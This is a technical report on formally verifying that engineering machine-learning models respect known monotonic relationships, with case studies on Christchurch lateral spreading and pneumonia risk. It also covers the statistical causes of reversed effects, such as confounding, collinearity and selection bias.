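The formula has to match the model exactly. XGBoost stores a starting value separately from its trees, and leaving it out would shift every prediction. XGBoost also uses 32-bit numbers, while the solver calculates exactly, so Kumar rounded the thresholds to match. Kumar then confirmed the violations by running each counterexample through the real model. A proof can't be confirmed this way because it produces no input to run, so a tester should also compare the formula with the model on ordinary cases. Kumar did this for a second type of model on 20 test sites, and the formula and the model agreed to within $10^{-12}$.

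### Proving a direction

A direction prior compares two predictions, so the query needs two copies of the model. To check that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk, the solver looks for a site and two levels of shaking such that

$$p_1 \le p_2 \quad \text{and} \quad f(w, \ell, s, p_1) > f(w, \ell, s, p_2),$$

where $s$ is the slope of the ground. Adding a tolerance to the right-hand side of the second inequality makes the solver ignore tiny reversals. The second copy doubles the length of the formula, and the proof took 480 seconds for one of Kumar's models.

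Checking each tree separately is much faster. If no tree's output falls as shaking increases, their sum can't fall either. In the two-tree example, the first tree's output rises with shaking whether the groundwater is shallow (0.3 to 0.5) or deep (−0.1 to 0.05), and the second tree ignores shaking. The model therefore never reverses the effect of shaking, even though it breaks the rule about deep groundwater. Kumar checked all 100 trees this way in 0.6 seconds, for the model that had taken 480 seconds.

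This shortcut is sufficient but not necessary, because trees that fall in places can add up to a model that never does:

| Shaking | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 g | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 to 0.50 g | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Above 0.50 g | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Tree 1 fails the check, but the sum never falls because the two trees offset each other, which they do only because both change at exactly 0.50 g. If tree 2 changed at 0.51 g, the sum would drop to 0.2 between 0.50 g and 0.51 g. A tree that fails the check is therefore a good place to look for a reversal, but only the two-copy query can determine whether the model has one. The shortcut works best on models trained with monotone constraints, which prevent any tree from reversing the relationship.

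### The Christchurch study

Kumar applied these methods to lateral spreading. Earthquake shaking can make loose, waterlogged soil behave like a liquid. The ground above it then moves sideways towards a free face, damaging pipes and foundations. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. Remote sensing showed that the ground had moved more than 0.3 m at 42% of them. The models use the four inputs $w$, $\ell$, $s$ and $p$.

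Kumar wrote four specifications:

| | Specification | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A | No predicted spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 m | A local threshold, set above the 3 to 4 m at which earlier research found surface effects negligible |
| B | Stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk | Soil dynamics; holds at any site |
| C | No predicted spreading more than 2.5 km from a free face with shaking below 0.35 g | Christchurch records: no documented spreading so far away, and none confirmed below 0.37 g |
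| D | The same as C, but only for slopes below 0.1% | A narrower version of C |

Only B is a physical law and a direction prior. The thresholds in the other three would need new values elsewhere. Any model that satisfies C also satisfies D, so D isn't independent of C.

Kumar checked two types of model, XGBoost and an explainable boosting machine, over the observed range of the inputs. The explainable boosting machine sums a learned curve for each input and a table for each of several pairs of inputs.

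| Model | Inputs with a constrained direction | Test accuracy | Specifications violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | None | 82.5% | A, B, C, D |
| XGBoost | Groundwater depth, distance, shaking | 69.3% | A, C, D |
| Additive | None | 80.1% | A, B, C, D |
| Additive | Shaking | 70.5% | A, C, D |
| Additive | All four | 67.2% | A |

The loss of accuracy is large. A model that always predicted no spreading would be right at 58% of the sites and would satisfy all four specifications. The fully constrained model is only about nine percentage points more accurate and still violates one of them.

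Constraining the direction doesn't guarantee A, because A limits the prediction itself, which can still exceed 50% at 5 m if the site is close to a riverbank. For the fully constrained model, the solver found a site with groundwater at 5.003 m and a predicted probability of 50.3%. Kumar calls this a thin margin, but a solver returns any counterexample, not necessarily the worst one. If a model is monotone in all four inputs, its highest prediction for deep groundwater must be at the corner of the range where groundwater is just deeper than 5 m, the distance to the free face is zero, and slope and shaking are at their maximum. Kumar's counterexample had a slope of only 2.5% and shaking of 0.46 g, so the worst violation may be larger. Running the model once at that corner would measure it.

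### How serious the violations are

The verdicts in the table don't distinguish between trivial and serious violations. For C, unconstrained XGBoost predicted spreading at a site 2.501 km from a free face. According to Kumar, the violating region extends only from 2.500 to 2.505 km, on nearly flat ground. The grid of 1.6 billion points missed it because neighbouring points were about 16 m apart in distance. The model's limit differs from the rule's 2.5 km limit by only 5 m, so moving the rule's limit to 2.51 km would remove the violation.

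The violation of A is much more robust. Kumar moved the groundwater threshold in steps from 3 m to 6 m, and unconstrained XGBoost violated A at every threshold. The solver's counterexample at 5 m had a predicted probability of 52%, but the same model gave another site, with groundwater at 5.65 m, a probability of 91%.

For B, the reported counterexample is a site where raising the shaking from 0.42 to 0.52 g lowers the log-odds by 0.15, which lowers the probability by at most about four percentage points. The solver wasn't looking for the largest reversal, so others may be larger. To find the largest, a tester has to use an optimiser or repeat the query with larger tolerances.

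Kumar also trained 33 variants of the models, varying the number and depth of trees and the number of paired inputs. Kumar tested them by raising the shaking step by step at 120 sampled site profiles and counting the profiles in which the predicted risk never fell, rather than formally checking B on every variant.

| Model family | Variants | Test accuracy | Profiles with no fall |
|---|---|---|---|
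| XGBoost, unconstrained | 12 | 74.0–84.2% | 0% |
| XGBoost, constrained | 12 | 68.3–70.0% | 100% |
| Additive, unconstrained | 4 | 74.6–80.1% | 3.3% |
| Additive, shaking constrained | 4 | 67.9–70.5% | 100% |
| Additive, all four inputs constrained | 1 | 67.2% | 100% |

Even the least accurate unconstrained variant scored higher than the best constrained one. No variant combined accuracy above 80% with full compliance on B. Constraints reduce accuracy far less in some other fields, so the size of this gap may be specific to the Christchurch data.

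Kumar reports that the unconstrained additive model violates B because its curve for shaking has 272 falling segments. As with the per-tree shortcut, falling segments in one term don't prove that the whole model's predictions fall, because the tables for pairs of inputs could offset them. The sampled profiles, however, also show that the predictions of unconstrained additive models do fall.

### What SHAP showed at a counterexample

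Kumar computed SHAP values for the site with groundwater at 5.65 m and a predicted probability of 91%. Distance to the free face contributed +1.67 to the log-odds, shaking +0.61 and slope +0.52. Groundwater depth contributed −0.12, the smallest of the four. An engineer reading these values would see strong shaking on a steep slope and probably accept the prediction, although the groundwater depth should have ruled it out.

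The SHAP values correctly showed that groundwater depth lowered the prediction, but by far too little. That small value is a sign of the fault, but the engineer would need to know how large the effect should have been to notice it. SHAP did better on B, where the plot for shaking across all the test sites dropped visibly between 0.42 and 0.52 g, although charts of individual predictions didn't show this.

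### Testing models that the solver can't read

An engineer who has only a model's predictions can't translate the model into a formula. In 2020, Sharma and Wehrheim introduced verification-based testing, in which a solver instead searches a decision tree that imitates the model. Their example tree for loan decisions classifies all its training cases correctly, and in those cases a longer work contract never leads to a smaller loan. The solver still found an applicant with an income of $30,000 whose loan falls from high to medium when the contract lengthens from 9 to 10.

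To get more than one candidate from each tree, they tell the solver not to repeat earlier values, or they reverse one question at a time along the path through the tree. In most of their trials, they found a real counterexample after retraining the tree ten or fewer times.

The 90 models in these trials came from training nine learning algorithms on ten data sets. Verification-based testing found reversals in 68 models, random testing with spread-out cases in 58, and ordinary random testing in 42. Verification-based testing missed reversals that random testing found in nine models, all trained on two data sets where the models were inaccurate and the trees approximated them poorly.

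Two of the 68 were models that LightGBM had trained with monotone constraints, and neither random method found their reversals. Models trained with such constraints are therefore still worth checking for reversals, although this result concerns software from 2020.

### Certifying neural networks

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved directions for networks built from ReLU units. Such a unit returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. With one hidden layer, the network and its slope in input $j$ are

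$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i a_i \max(0,\; \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \sum_{i \text{ on}} a_i w_{ij},$$

where $a_i$, $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights that training has set. The slope depends only on which units are on. Liu and colleagues represent each unit by a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and add linear constraints that tie these variables to the inputs. They then minimise the slope over the whole input range by mixed-integer linear programming, a standard method for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the minimum isn't negative, the network never reverses the effect.

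The constraints matter because some combinations of units never occur. Take

$$f = 2\max(0, x) - 1.5\max(0, x + y - 1)$$

with $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1. If only the second unit were on, the slope in $x$ would be −1.5. But the second unit is on only where $x$ is at least $1 - y$, and the first unit is on there too. The slope is therefore either 2 or 0.5, and the network passes. A simple check of the signs of the weights would have rejected it. In one network that Liu and colleagues certified, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a constrained input to the output had a negative product of weights.

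With 100 units in the first layer, certification took less than four seconds. Liu and colleagues considered exact solutions impractical at around 1,000 on-off variables, but a non-negative lower bound on the slope is enough for a proof, and solvers can supply lower bounds before they finish. For deeper networks, Liu's team certifies two layers at a time. Like the per-tree check, this is sufficient but not necessary, because a network can be monotone even if some pairs of layers aren't.

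*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) translates ReLU networks into formulas for an SMT solver instead.

### How far the methods scale

Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Wurm (2026) shows in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that checking a ReLU network for monotonicity is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but no known method with a running time polynomial in the size of the network can always prove that none exists.

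Wurm's argument converts a logic problem, whether a given formula can be true, into a question about a network. From any formula of a standard type, one can build a ReLU network $g$ that outputs 0 everywhere if the formula can never be true, and reaches 1 somewhere if it can. Wurm then adds an input $t$ between 0 and 1 and makes the output $\max(0, g - t)$. Wherever $g$ is positive, raising $t$ from 0 lowers the output. The new network therefore decreases in $t$ somewhere exactly when the formula can be true, so a fast method for proving monotonicity would also solve the logic problem. The same argument shows that networks with smooth units are at least as hard to check. According to Wurm, this is why existing checkers either handle only piecewise linear models or sometimes fail to reach an answer.

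These results concern the worst case, and practical tools do better on many real networks. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes branch and bound as the state of the art. The verifier first computes a quick, conservative bound on the output over the whole input range. If the bound satisfies the specification, the proof is complete. If not, the network may violate the specification or the bound may just be too loose, so the verifier splits the problem into smaller parts and checks each one. Methods that encode the whole network exactly still can't handle large networks.

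Researchers have checked tree ensembles much larger than Kumar's models, but for related properties rather than for direction itself. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) write in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* that they knew of no tool that checked tree ensembles for monotonicity. Their own tool looks for glitches, where the output abruptly rises and then falls, or falls and then rises, as one input increases. A glitch violates any direction prior on that input because the output moves both ways. But a model that steadily reverses an effect has no glitch, so passing this check doesn't show that the direction is right.

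Their tool handled most ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8, with hundreds of inputs, in about an hour and a half. They also compared solvers by querying each input of 15 models separately, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per query. The mixed-integer solver Gurobi finished all but 24 of about 1,060 queries, while Z3, the SMT solver that Kumar used, finished none on ten of the models. A direction query needs only two copies of the ensemble, whereas a glitch query needs three, so mixed-integer programming should also be able to check directions in ensembles of this size.

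In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ask whether changing certain inputs, such as a person's sex or age, can alter a model's decision. They analyzed ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8. They also prove that the problem is hard even when each tree has only one split. Direction is easy to check for such a model because it is a sum of separate step curves, one for each input, and the tester only has to see whether a curve ever falls.

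A single counterexample doesn't show how widespread a fault is, so *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts the regions of the input space in which the model is sensitive, with a guaranteed limit on the count's error. The tests used 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. A similar count of reversals would be useful, but a tiny region would count as much as a large one.

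### What a proof covers

A proof applies to one trained model, one rule and one range of inputs. Kumar's range included all but two of the 7,291 sites. Outside that range, the models may reverse any effect. Retraining a model produces different trees, so the tester has to repeat the proof.

The solver gives every input within the range equal weight, even those that will never occur. Only four of the recorded sites meet the conditions of C, and only one meets those of D. A model that breaks either rule may never make a wrong prediction in practice because of it. Varshney and colleagues address this problem by requiring the solver's examples to stay close to the training data. A tester can also add known physical limits to the query. For concrete, the query could require the ingredient volumes to add up to one, and the second copy of the mix could contain more water and correspondingly less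 cement. However, conditions this strict may exclude unusual designs that an optimiser would later propose.

Chandra and colleagues point out that some non-monotone behaviour also appears in the training data, and argue that counting it as a fault would produce many false alarms. Their main example is a public benchmark with numbered inputs and no stated physical direction. For a rule like B, agreement with the data is a weaker reason to excuse such behaviour, because the data may be misleading.

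Vidot (2022), in *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a doctoral thesis carried out with Airbus, studies a neural network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. At the same speed and weight, the network should never predict a shorter distance on a wet runway than on a dry one. Runway state is a category, so a slope can't be used to check this, and Vidot compares two copies of the network instead.

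The method divides the input space into cells and uses mixed-integer programming to sort them into cells where the rule always holds, cells where it always fails and cells where it holds only in parts. If, out of 100 equal cells, the rule fails throughout 3 and in parts of 5 more, violations occupy between 3% and 8% of the space. Splitting the 5 mixed cells into smaller ones narrows that range. The method also locates the violations, so an aircraft could switch to a conventional calculation in those conditions. Vidot argues that a network with known faults could then be certifiable if the system as a whole prevents them from causing harm. Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024) develop the same case study in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* and expect that future aviation rules may require formal checks of monotonicity.

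## Why do accurate models learn reversed effects, and when is the expectation itself wrong?

A counterexample proves that a model contains a reversal but doesn't identify the cause, which determines the remedy. A monotone constraint won't repair a column with the wrong units, and if the expected direction is wrong, the constraint will make a good model worse.

### Design choices that confound the data

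Engineers choose many of the values that end up in engineering records, and they choose them with the physics in mind. Suppose the life of a pipe, in years, falls by 2 per unit of pressure $p$ and rises by 3 per unit of wall thickness $t$:

$$L = L_0 - 2p + 3t$$

Because pressure shortens life, the engineers add one unit of thickness for each unit of pressure, so $t = t_0 + p$. If nobody recorded the thickness, the records relate life to pressure alone:

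$$L = (L_0 + 3t_0) + (-2 + 3 \times 1)\,p = \text{constant} + p$$

In these records, high-pressure pipes last longer. A linear model and a boosted-tree model will both learn the slope of +1, and data on more pipes will make the estimate more precise without changing its sign.

The general formula follows in one step. Let the output be $y = a + \beta x + \gamma z + e$, where $z$ is the unrecorded variable and the noise $e$ is unrelated to $x$. The fitted slope of $y$ against $x$ alone is

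$$b = \frac{\text{Cov}(x, y)}{\text{Var}(x)} = \frac{\beta\,\text{Var}(x) + \gamma\,\text{Cov}(x, z)}{\text{Var}(x)} = \beta + \gamma\delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{\text{Cov}(x, z)}{\text{Var}(x)}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the average rise in $z$ per unit of $x$. The slope's sign reverses when $\gamma\delta$ has the opposite sign to $\beta$ and a larger magnitude. If engineers exactly compensated for pressure, they would add two-thirds of a unit of thickness per unit of pressure, and the slope would be zero. Any extra safety margin for high-pressure pipes would give the slope the opposite sign to $\beta$.

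The slope of +1 is right for predicting how long a pipe from this stock will last, but not for predicting what happens when an operator raises the pressure in a pipe already in the ground. Each added unit of pressure shortens that pipe's life by two years, although the model predicts a gain of one year.

Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) uses simple regression models to show that including the confounder as an input is enough to cancel its effect. That would work for the pipes if thickness varied somewhat at each pressure.

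Recording the variable doesn't always prevent a reversed effect. Washington State tracked the roughness of its roads from 1983 to 1999, and an earlier model fitted to these data implied that roads deteriorate more slowly under heavy traffic. The data included the thickness of each road's latest overlay (a new layer of asphalt). But engineers put thicker overlays on roads that wear faster, partly for reasons that aren't in the data, so the recorded thickness also reflects those reasons.

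Gayah and Madanat (2017), in *Accounting for Endogeneity in Maintenance Decisions and Overlay Thickness*, replaced the recorded thickness with thickness predicted by a separate model from traffic, earlier roughness, time since maintenance and temperature. They also added a correction for the engineers' choice of treatment. In their model, fitted to about 60,000 observations, more accumulated traffic made roads roughen faster. They credit the correction for the change of sign, which is plausible, but they compared their model with the older published one and did not refit their own without the correction. The predicted thickness should also depend on a variable that affects roughness only through thickness, but traffic, earlier roughness and temperature all affect roughness directly.

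The best-known precedent comes from medicine, where a 1990s project to predict deaths from pneumonia produced a rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* explains that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, from AAAS, adds that people with asthma probably also seek care sooner. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatic patients in danger. Treatment choices may also explain the bladder cancer reversal.

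The project's neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project still chose logistic regression. The regression model had learned the same asthma effect, but changing one weight would correct it, and nobody could tell what similar patterns the network contained. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to data on 14,199 patients from the same project. Asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain.

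### Correlated inputs and unstable signs

Suppose the pipe records do include thickness, but the engineers followed their rule exactly. A linear model then can't separate the effects of pressure and thickness. Slopes of −2 for pressure and 3 for thickness give the same predictions for every recorded pipe as slopes of 3 and −2, because only the sum of the slopes affects those predictions. A strong but imperfect correlation causes a milder form of the problem.

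Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, analyse how it affects signs. Take two inputs, scaled to the same spread, with correlation $r$ between them and correlations $R_1$ and $R_2$ with the output. The fitted weights are

$$w_1 = \frac{R_1 - rR_2}{1 - r^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{R_2 - rR_1}{1 - r^2}.$$

The second weight is negative whenever $R_2$ is less than $rR_1$, even if $R_2$ is strongly positive. With $r = 0.95$ and $R_1 = 0.60$, a small change in $R_2$ is enough to reverse it:

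| $R_2$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | R² of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.79 | −0.21 | 0.364 |
| 0.59 | 0.41 | +0.21 | 0.364 |

Sampling noise can easily produce such a change. The variance of a weight is approximately

$$\text{Var}(w_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N} \times \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance that the inputs leave unexplained, $N$ the number of cases and $R_j^2$ the share of input $j$ that the other inputs predict. The last factor is the variance inflation factor. In the example it is about 10, and with 100 cases the standard error of $w_2$ is about 0.26, which is larger than the weight itself.

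Sharma and colleagues fitted linear models to predict the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting from 81 inputs computed from its composition. With 810 materials per fit, the weights varied across 500 resampled fits by about as much as their average size, or more. With 16,200 materials, the weights were stable and the model explained 73.5% of the variation in the test data. But the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic masses, which carry nearly the same information, had weights of opposite sign.

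More data therefore removes the instability but not the opposite signs, which may be correct. If the ordinary mean of the masses rises while their geometric mean stays fixed, the masses must have become more unequal, so a prior about heavier elements doesn't apply to that change.

Accuracy barely constrains the individual weights of two inputs that rise and fall together. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes the prediction only through the difference between the inputs, which hardly varies. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, makes the weights more stable. But under a strong penalty, each weight takes the sign of the plain correlation between its input and the output. In the pipe records, that correlation is positive for pressure, so ridge would stabilise the wrong sign. Sharma and colleagues also warn that the pattern of weights can change drastically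 with the strength of the penalty while accuracy stays almost the same.

### Sparse data, noise and measurement error

When there are few cases, noise can determine the sign of a learned effect. The Federal Highway Administration's repeat batches had a scatter of 3.4 MPa in strength, and in Abrams's formula strength falls by 3.7 MPa as the water-to-cement ratio rises from 0.45 to 0.50. Given these figures, if the data contain one mix at each ratio and the noise is normally distributed, the wetter mix will test stronger about 22% of the time. With ten mixes at each ratio, the wetter group will have the higher average less than 1% of the time. A tree that splits between the two ratios will learn whichever direction appears in the data.

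A data set can be large and still leave wide gaps. Esteghamati, Bean and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond development*, used 3,512 simulations of the shear strength of steel channels with slotted webs. The two most influential inputs, steel thickness and slot length, occurred in only nine combinations. The researchers tested a tuned random forest and a linear model, first on randomly held-out cases and then by holding out whole combinations:

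| Model | Error, random cases held out | Error, whole combinations held out |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 5,591 | 37,320 |
| Linear model | 20,830 | 26,674 |

The forest scored well only when it had trained on the same nine combinations. Esteghamati and colleagues did not test the directions of effects here, but the direction of an effect between two combinations depends on the predictions that the forest got wrong.

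Random error in measuring an input flattens that input's slope. In a linear model with a single input it doesn't reverse the slope, but it can reverse the slope of a correlated input. Suppose thickness varies around the engineers' rule with variance $\sigma_u^2$, and the recorded thickness contains measurement error with variance $\sigma_m^2$. A linear fit to pressure and recorded thickness then gives pressure a slope of

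$$1 - 3\lambda, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_m^2}.$$

With perfect measurements, $\lambda$ is 1 and the slope is the correct −2. If the error variance is more than twice the real variance around the rule, $\lambda$ is below one-third and the slope is positive. A thickness column measured this badly therefore does not correct the reversal.

### Selection of what was tested

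Leaving cases out of the records can also create a trend. Suppose a producer makes dry mixes with a strength of 42 MPa and wet ones with 27 MPa. One mix in ten of each kind contains an unrecorded admixture that adds 20 MPa. The producer keeps records only of mixes that reach 40 MPa. All the dry mixes qualify, with an average of 44 MPa. The only wet mixes that qualify are those with the admixture, at 47 MPa, so wetter concrete appears stronger in the records.

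Selection also affects laboratory data. A second data set that Esteghamati and colleagues used contains 164 tests of reinforced-concrete walls, all of which comply at least partly with the American code for earthquake-resistant walls. A model trained on them therefore learns from walls whose proportions already reflect the code's rules, much as the pipes reflect the engineers' thickness rule.

### Equally accurate models with different effects

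When the data don't determine an effect, models can learn different versions of it and still be equally accurate. *Shear strength prediction of RC beams using mechanics-informed machine learning* (2026) describes nine algorithms trained on tests of 193 reinforced-concrete beams that failed in shear. The models were accurate, but their SHAP importance rankings were inconsistent with one another until the researchers built the inputs from mechanics theory. An importance ranking doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the predicted strength, so the study doesn't show whether any of the models reversed an effect, and models that agree can all be wrong in the same way.

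Esteghamati and colleagues used wall tests to predict drift capacity, which is how far a wall can sway before it loses strength. Two random forests, each with four inputs and sharing only the wall's slenderness, explained 51% and 52% of the variation in the test data. They also compared a forest with a support vector machine, which predicts from a case's similarity to training cases. One input was the amount of confining steel at the wall's edges, relative to what the code requires. According to the SHAP plots, more of this steel raised the predicted drift capacity in the support vector machine but lowered it in the forest at high values.

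Confining steel lets concrete deform further before it crushes, so the support vector machine probably has the right direction. But the evidence that the two models conflict comes from SHAP plots, and only direct tests on both models could confirm it.

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and 85 to predict red wine quality. They kept every model whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. For pairs of models with the same most important input, they shifted that input and compared how the predictions changed. The pairs disagreed on the direction of the change in 1% to 2% of comparisons for houses and 14% for wine.

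All 16 housing models were variants of gradient boosting, which may explain why they agreed so often. The test covered only the most important input, on which good models should be most likely to agree, so these rates may understate disagreement on less important inputs. The test also used only 50 cases per data set, and neither data set comes from engineering.

### Why test accuracy can't expose a shared reversal

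Test data usually come from the same records as the training data, so they contain the same confounding, and a model with a reversed effect can score better on them than a model with the true one. Suppose pressure in the pipe records has a standard deviation of 2, and thickness varies around the engineers' rule with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the models lack the thickness column, one with the reversed slope of +1 has an R² of 0.64 on new pipes from the same stock. One with the true slope of −2 has an R² of −5.1, which is far worse than predicting the average every time.

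A missing input sometimes lowers the score. When Esteghamati and colleagues replaced the shear stress on the walls with all the other available inputs, the forest's test R² fell by 23.5%. But the score falls only if no other input can stand in for the missing one. In the pipe records, pressure stands in for thickness.

Test data can expose the reversal only if they don't follow the same pattern as the training data. If the engineers later gave every new pipe the same wall, life would fall with pressure among the new pipes, and the reversed model would fail badly. Esteghamati and colleagues recommend this kind of stress test, using data chosen to differ from the training set.

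### Deciding whether the model, the data or the prior is at fault

When a model conflicts with a prior, the cheapest checks should come first:

1. Check the units and the coding of the input and the output.
2. Stratify the data: compare cases that differ in the input but are alike in whatever might confound it.
3. Add the missing variable and refit the model.
4. Refit on resamples of the data, and with a different type of model.
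5. Run a controlled experiment or a trusted simulation in which only the input changes.

Coding errors can be as simple as swapped labels, the likely fault in the heart disease study by Wu and colleagues. They can also affect only some of the values in a column. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, a code meaning that the rate was normal or had not been measured. A direction test that raised the heart rate from 0 to 20 would therefore compare a normal or unmeasured rate with a dangerous one.

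Stratifying works on the pipes even without a model. The table gives the lives of six pipes that follow the formula, with $L_0 = 20$:

| Pressure | Thickness 1 | Thickness 2 | Thickness 3 | Thickness 4 | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 24 | | | 22.5 |
| 2 | | 22 | 25 | | 23.5 |
| 3 | | | 23 | 26 | 24.5 |

Average pipe life rises with pressure overall, but it falls from 24 to 22 among pipes of thickness 2 and from 25 to 23 among pipes of thickness 3. If the trend within each group matches the prior expectation, the confounded data are at fault.

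Adding variables is risky because an analyst who tries enough of them can produce any sign. Hu and Yang (2026), in *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data*, prove that for any linear regression and any chosen set of coefficients, some added variable will reverse the signs of those coefficients without changing the signs of the others. Such variables are common enough that an analyst can probably find one in a large pool of candidates. The resulting model can look more statistically convincing than the original.

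The analyst should therefore choose the variable based on a known mechanism, before seeing how it affects the sign, and then check the result on independent data. The variable should also not be a consequence of the input. If pressure shortens a pipe's life by cracking the wall, adding crack length to the model removes the expected effect of pressure.

Resampling separates noise from confounding. If the sign changes from one resample to the next, the data can't determine the direction of the effect. A stable sign rules out noise as the cause, but the direction may still be wrong, since the slope of +1 for the pipes would appear in almost every resample. If only one type of model has the reversal, the cause is probably the model. If every type has it, the cause is more likely to be in the data, or the prior may be wrong.

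An experiment settles which direction is right because the experimenter sets the input independently of everything else. That makes $\delta$ zero in the formula for the fitted slope, which leaves only the true effect $\beta$. A simulation can do the same if its physics is more reliable than the prior.

### An audit with first-principles calculations

Mahshook and Banerjee (2026), in *Auditing Machine-Learning Models and Their Training Data with Explainability and First-Principles Verification*, used quantum-mechanical calculations as the final check on a model and its training data. The model is a random forest, built from a data set of 7,513 compounds, that predicts spin Hall conductivity from a compound's chemical composition. Spin Hall conductivity measures how strongly a material converts an electric current into a sideways flow of electron spin.

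Platinum compounds dominate the high end of the data. SHAP values suggested that the forest was using one input, a measure of the compound's p-type valence electrons, partly as a marker for platinum. A second, smoother type of model depended on this input in the same way, so the cause is probably in the data rather than the forest. If this is right, the forest should underestimate strong compounds that contain no platinum.

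Mahshook and Banerjee also noticed that the forest's prediction for hafnium carbide (HfC) was almost 200 times its training label, so one of the two had to be badly wrong. They calculated the conductivity of these suspicious cases and of several others. The values are peak conductivities in the field's usual unit, $(\hbar/e)$ S/cm:

| Compound | Reason for the check | Model | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
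| HgOsPb₂ | No platinum | 717 | 2,703 |
| HfC | Training label of only 3.62 | 695 | 120 |
| VPt₈ | High prediction | 1,452 | 1,393 |
| LiIr | High prediction | 1,141 | 1,826 |
| BiPt | Control | 814 | 1,229 |
| K₂Pb₂O₃ | Control | 11 | 85 |

The forest underestimated HgOsPb₂ by a factor of almost four, as the diagnosis implied. For HfC, the label was too low by a factor of about 30 and the prediction was too high by a factor of about 6, so an engineer who assumed that one of them must be right would have accepted a large error.

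The controls are less reassuring than Mahshook and Banerjee suggest. They report agreement within 8% for BiPt, but only after switching from the peak value to the value near the energy that matters in devices. The forest's prediction of the peak was a third too low. The calculations used to check the labels can also be wrong. The training labels came from the same general kind of calculation, and for another compound, W₃Ta, two published calculations gave 1,011 and 2,250. A disagreement by a factor of 30 is still strong evidence of a faulty label, but a factor of two would not be. Neither finding was a reversed direction, though the same approach would work for one if the output were calculated at two input values and the sign of the change compared with the model's.

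### When the expectation is wrong

Sometimes the expectation is wrong. Gayah and Madanat also modelled how Washington's engineers choose treatments for a road. In their model, older surfaces got less routine maintenance, the opposite of what one might expect. They explain that an agency puts off small repairs when it plans to lay a new overlay soon. The same model supports this, since a new overlay became more likely as the old one aged. But they proposed the explanation after seeing the result, and they call for checks on other agencies' data.

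In their results, more traffic makes a road roughen faster if maintenance is held fixed. When engineers can adjust maintenance in response to traffic, roughness is instead expected to fall by more as traffic rises, from a drop of 10.5 cm/km with no traffic in the current year to a drop of 20.9 cm/km at three standard deviations above the average. Over the same range, the chance of a new overlay rises from 4% to 11%. "Traffic makes roads rougher" is therefore a sound prior only if it includes the condition that maintenance stays fixed.

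Other expectations hold over only part of the range. Abrams's law, for example, holds for workable mixes but not for very dry ones. Naser adds that very wet mixes also deviate from the formula, but their strength still falls as water is added. A model may therefore be right to predict different values from the formula's for very wet mixes, but it is probably wrong if it predicts that adding water makes them stronger.

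Engineers can easily invent a mechanism to explain away a reversal, so an engineer who revises a prior after seeing the model needs independent evidence. A good explanation makes a further, testable prediction. For example, if agencies postpone small repairs because a new overlay is due, routine maintenance should not decline with age on roads where no overlay is planned.

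## How often do accurate models violate known directions?

No survey appears to have measured how often engineering models reverse known effects. Individual studies report anything from 0.008% to 100%, but averaging these figures would mean little. Some studies count single tests, while others count whole curves, river catchments or trained models, and their steps, tolerances and input ranges also differ. Failures may also be overrepresented, because researchers tend to look where they expect trouble and a striking failure is easier to publish than a finding of no reversals. The most detailed evidence comes from hydrology, where several groups have tested the same type of neural network for its response to warming.

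### How one model can score both 2% and 100%

Suppose a tester uses 100 mixes to check a model that predicts concrete strength. The tester raises each mix's water-to-cement ratio from 0.30 to 0.80 in 50 steps of 0.01. For every mix, the predicted strength falls by 0.5 MPa at each step except the one from 0.60 to 0.61, where it rises by 1 MPa.

The model fails 100 of the 5,000 tests, a violation rate of 2%. But all 100 curves contain a reversal, so the rate by profile is 100%. With steps of 0.10, the rate is zero, because the jump is smaller than the fall over the rest of the step.

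If each curve has $m$ steps and a share $q$ of the curves contains at least one reversal, the share $p$ of steps that fail must satisfy

$$\frac{q}{m} \le p \le q,$$

because a failing curve has at least one failing step and at most $m$. Kumar found a fall in every sampled site profile of the unconstrained XGBoost models of ground failure. With 50 steps per profile, that result would be compatible with any rate from 2% to 100% of steps. It shows that the reversals aren't confined to a few sites, but not how much of the shaking range they affect.

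### Rainfall, warming and river flow

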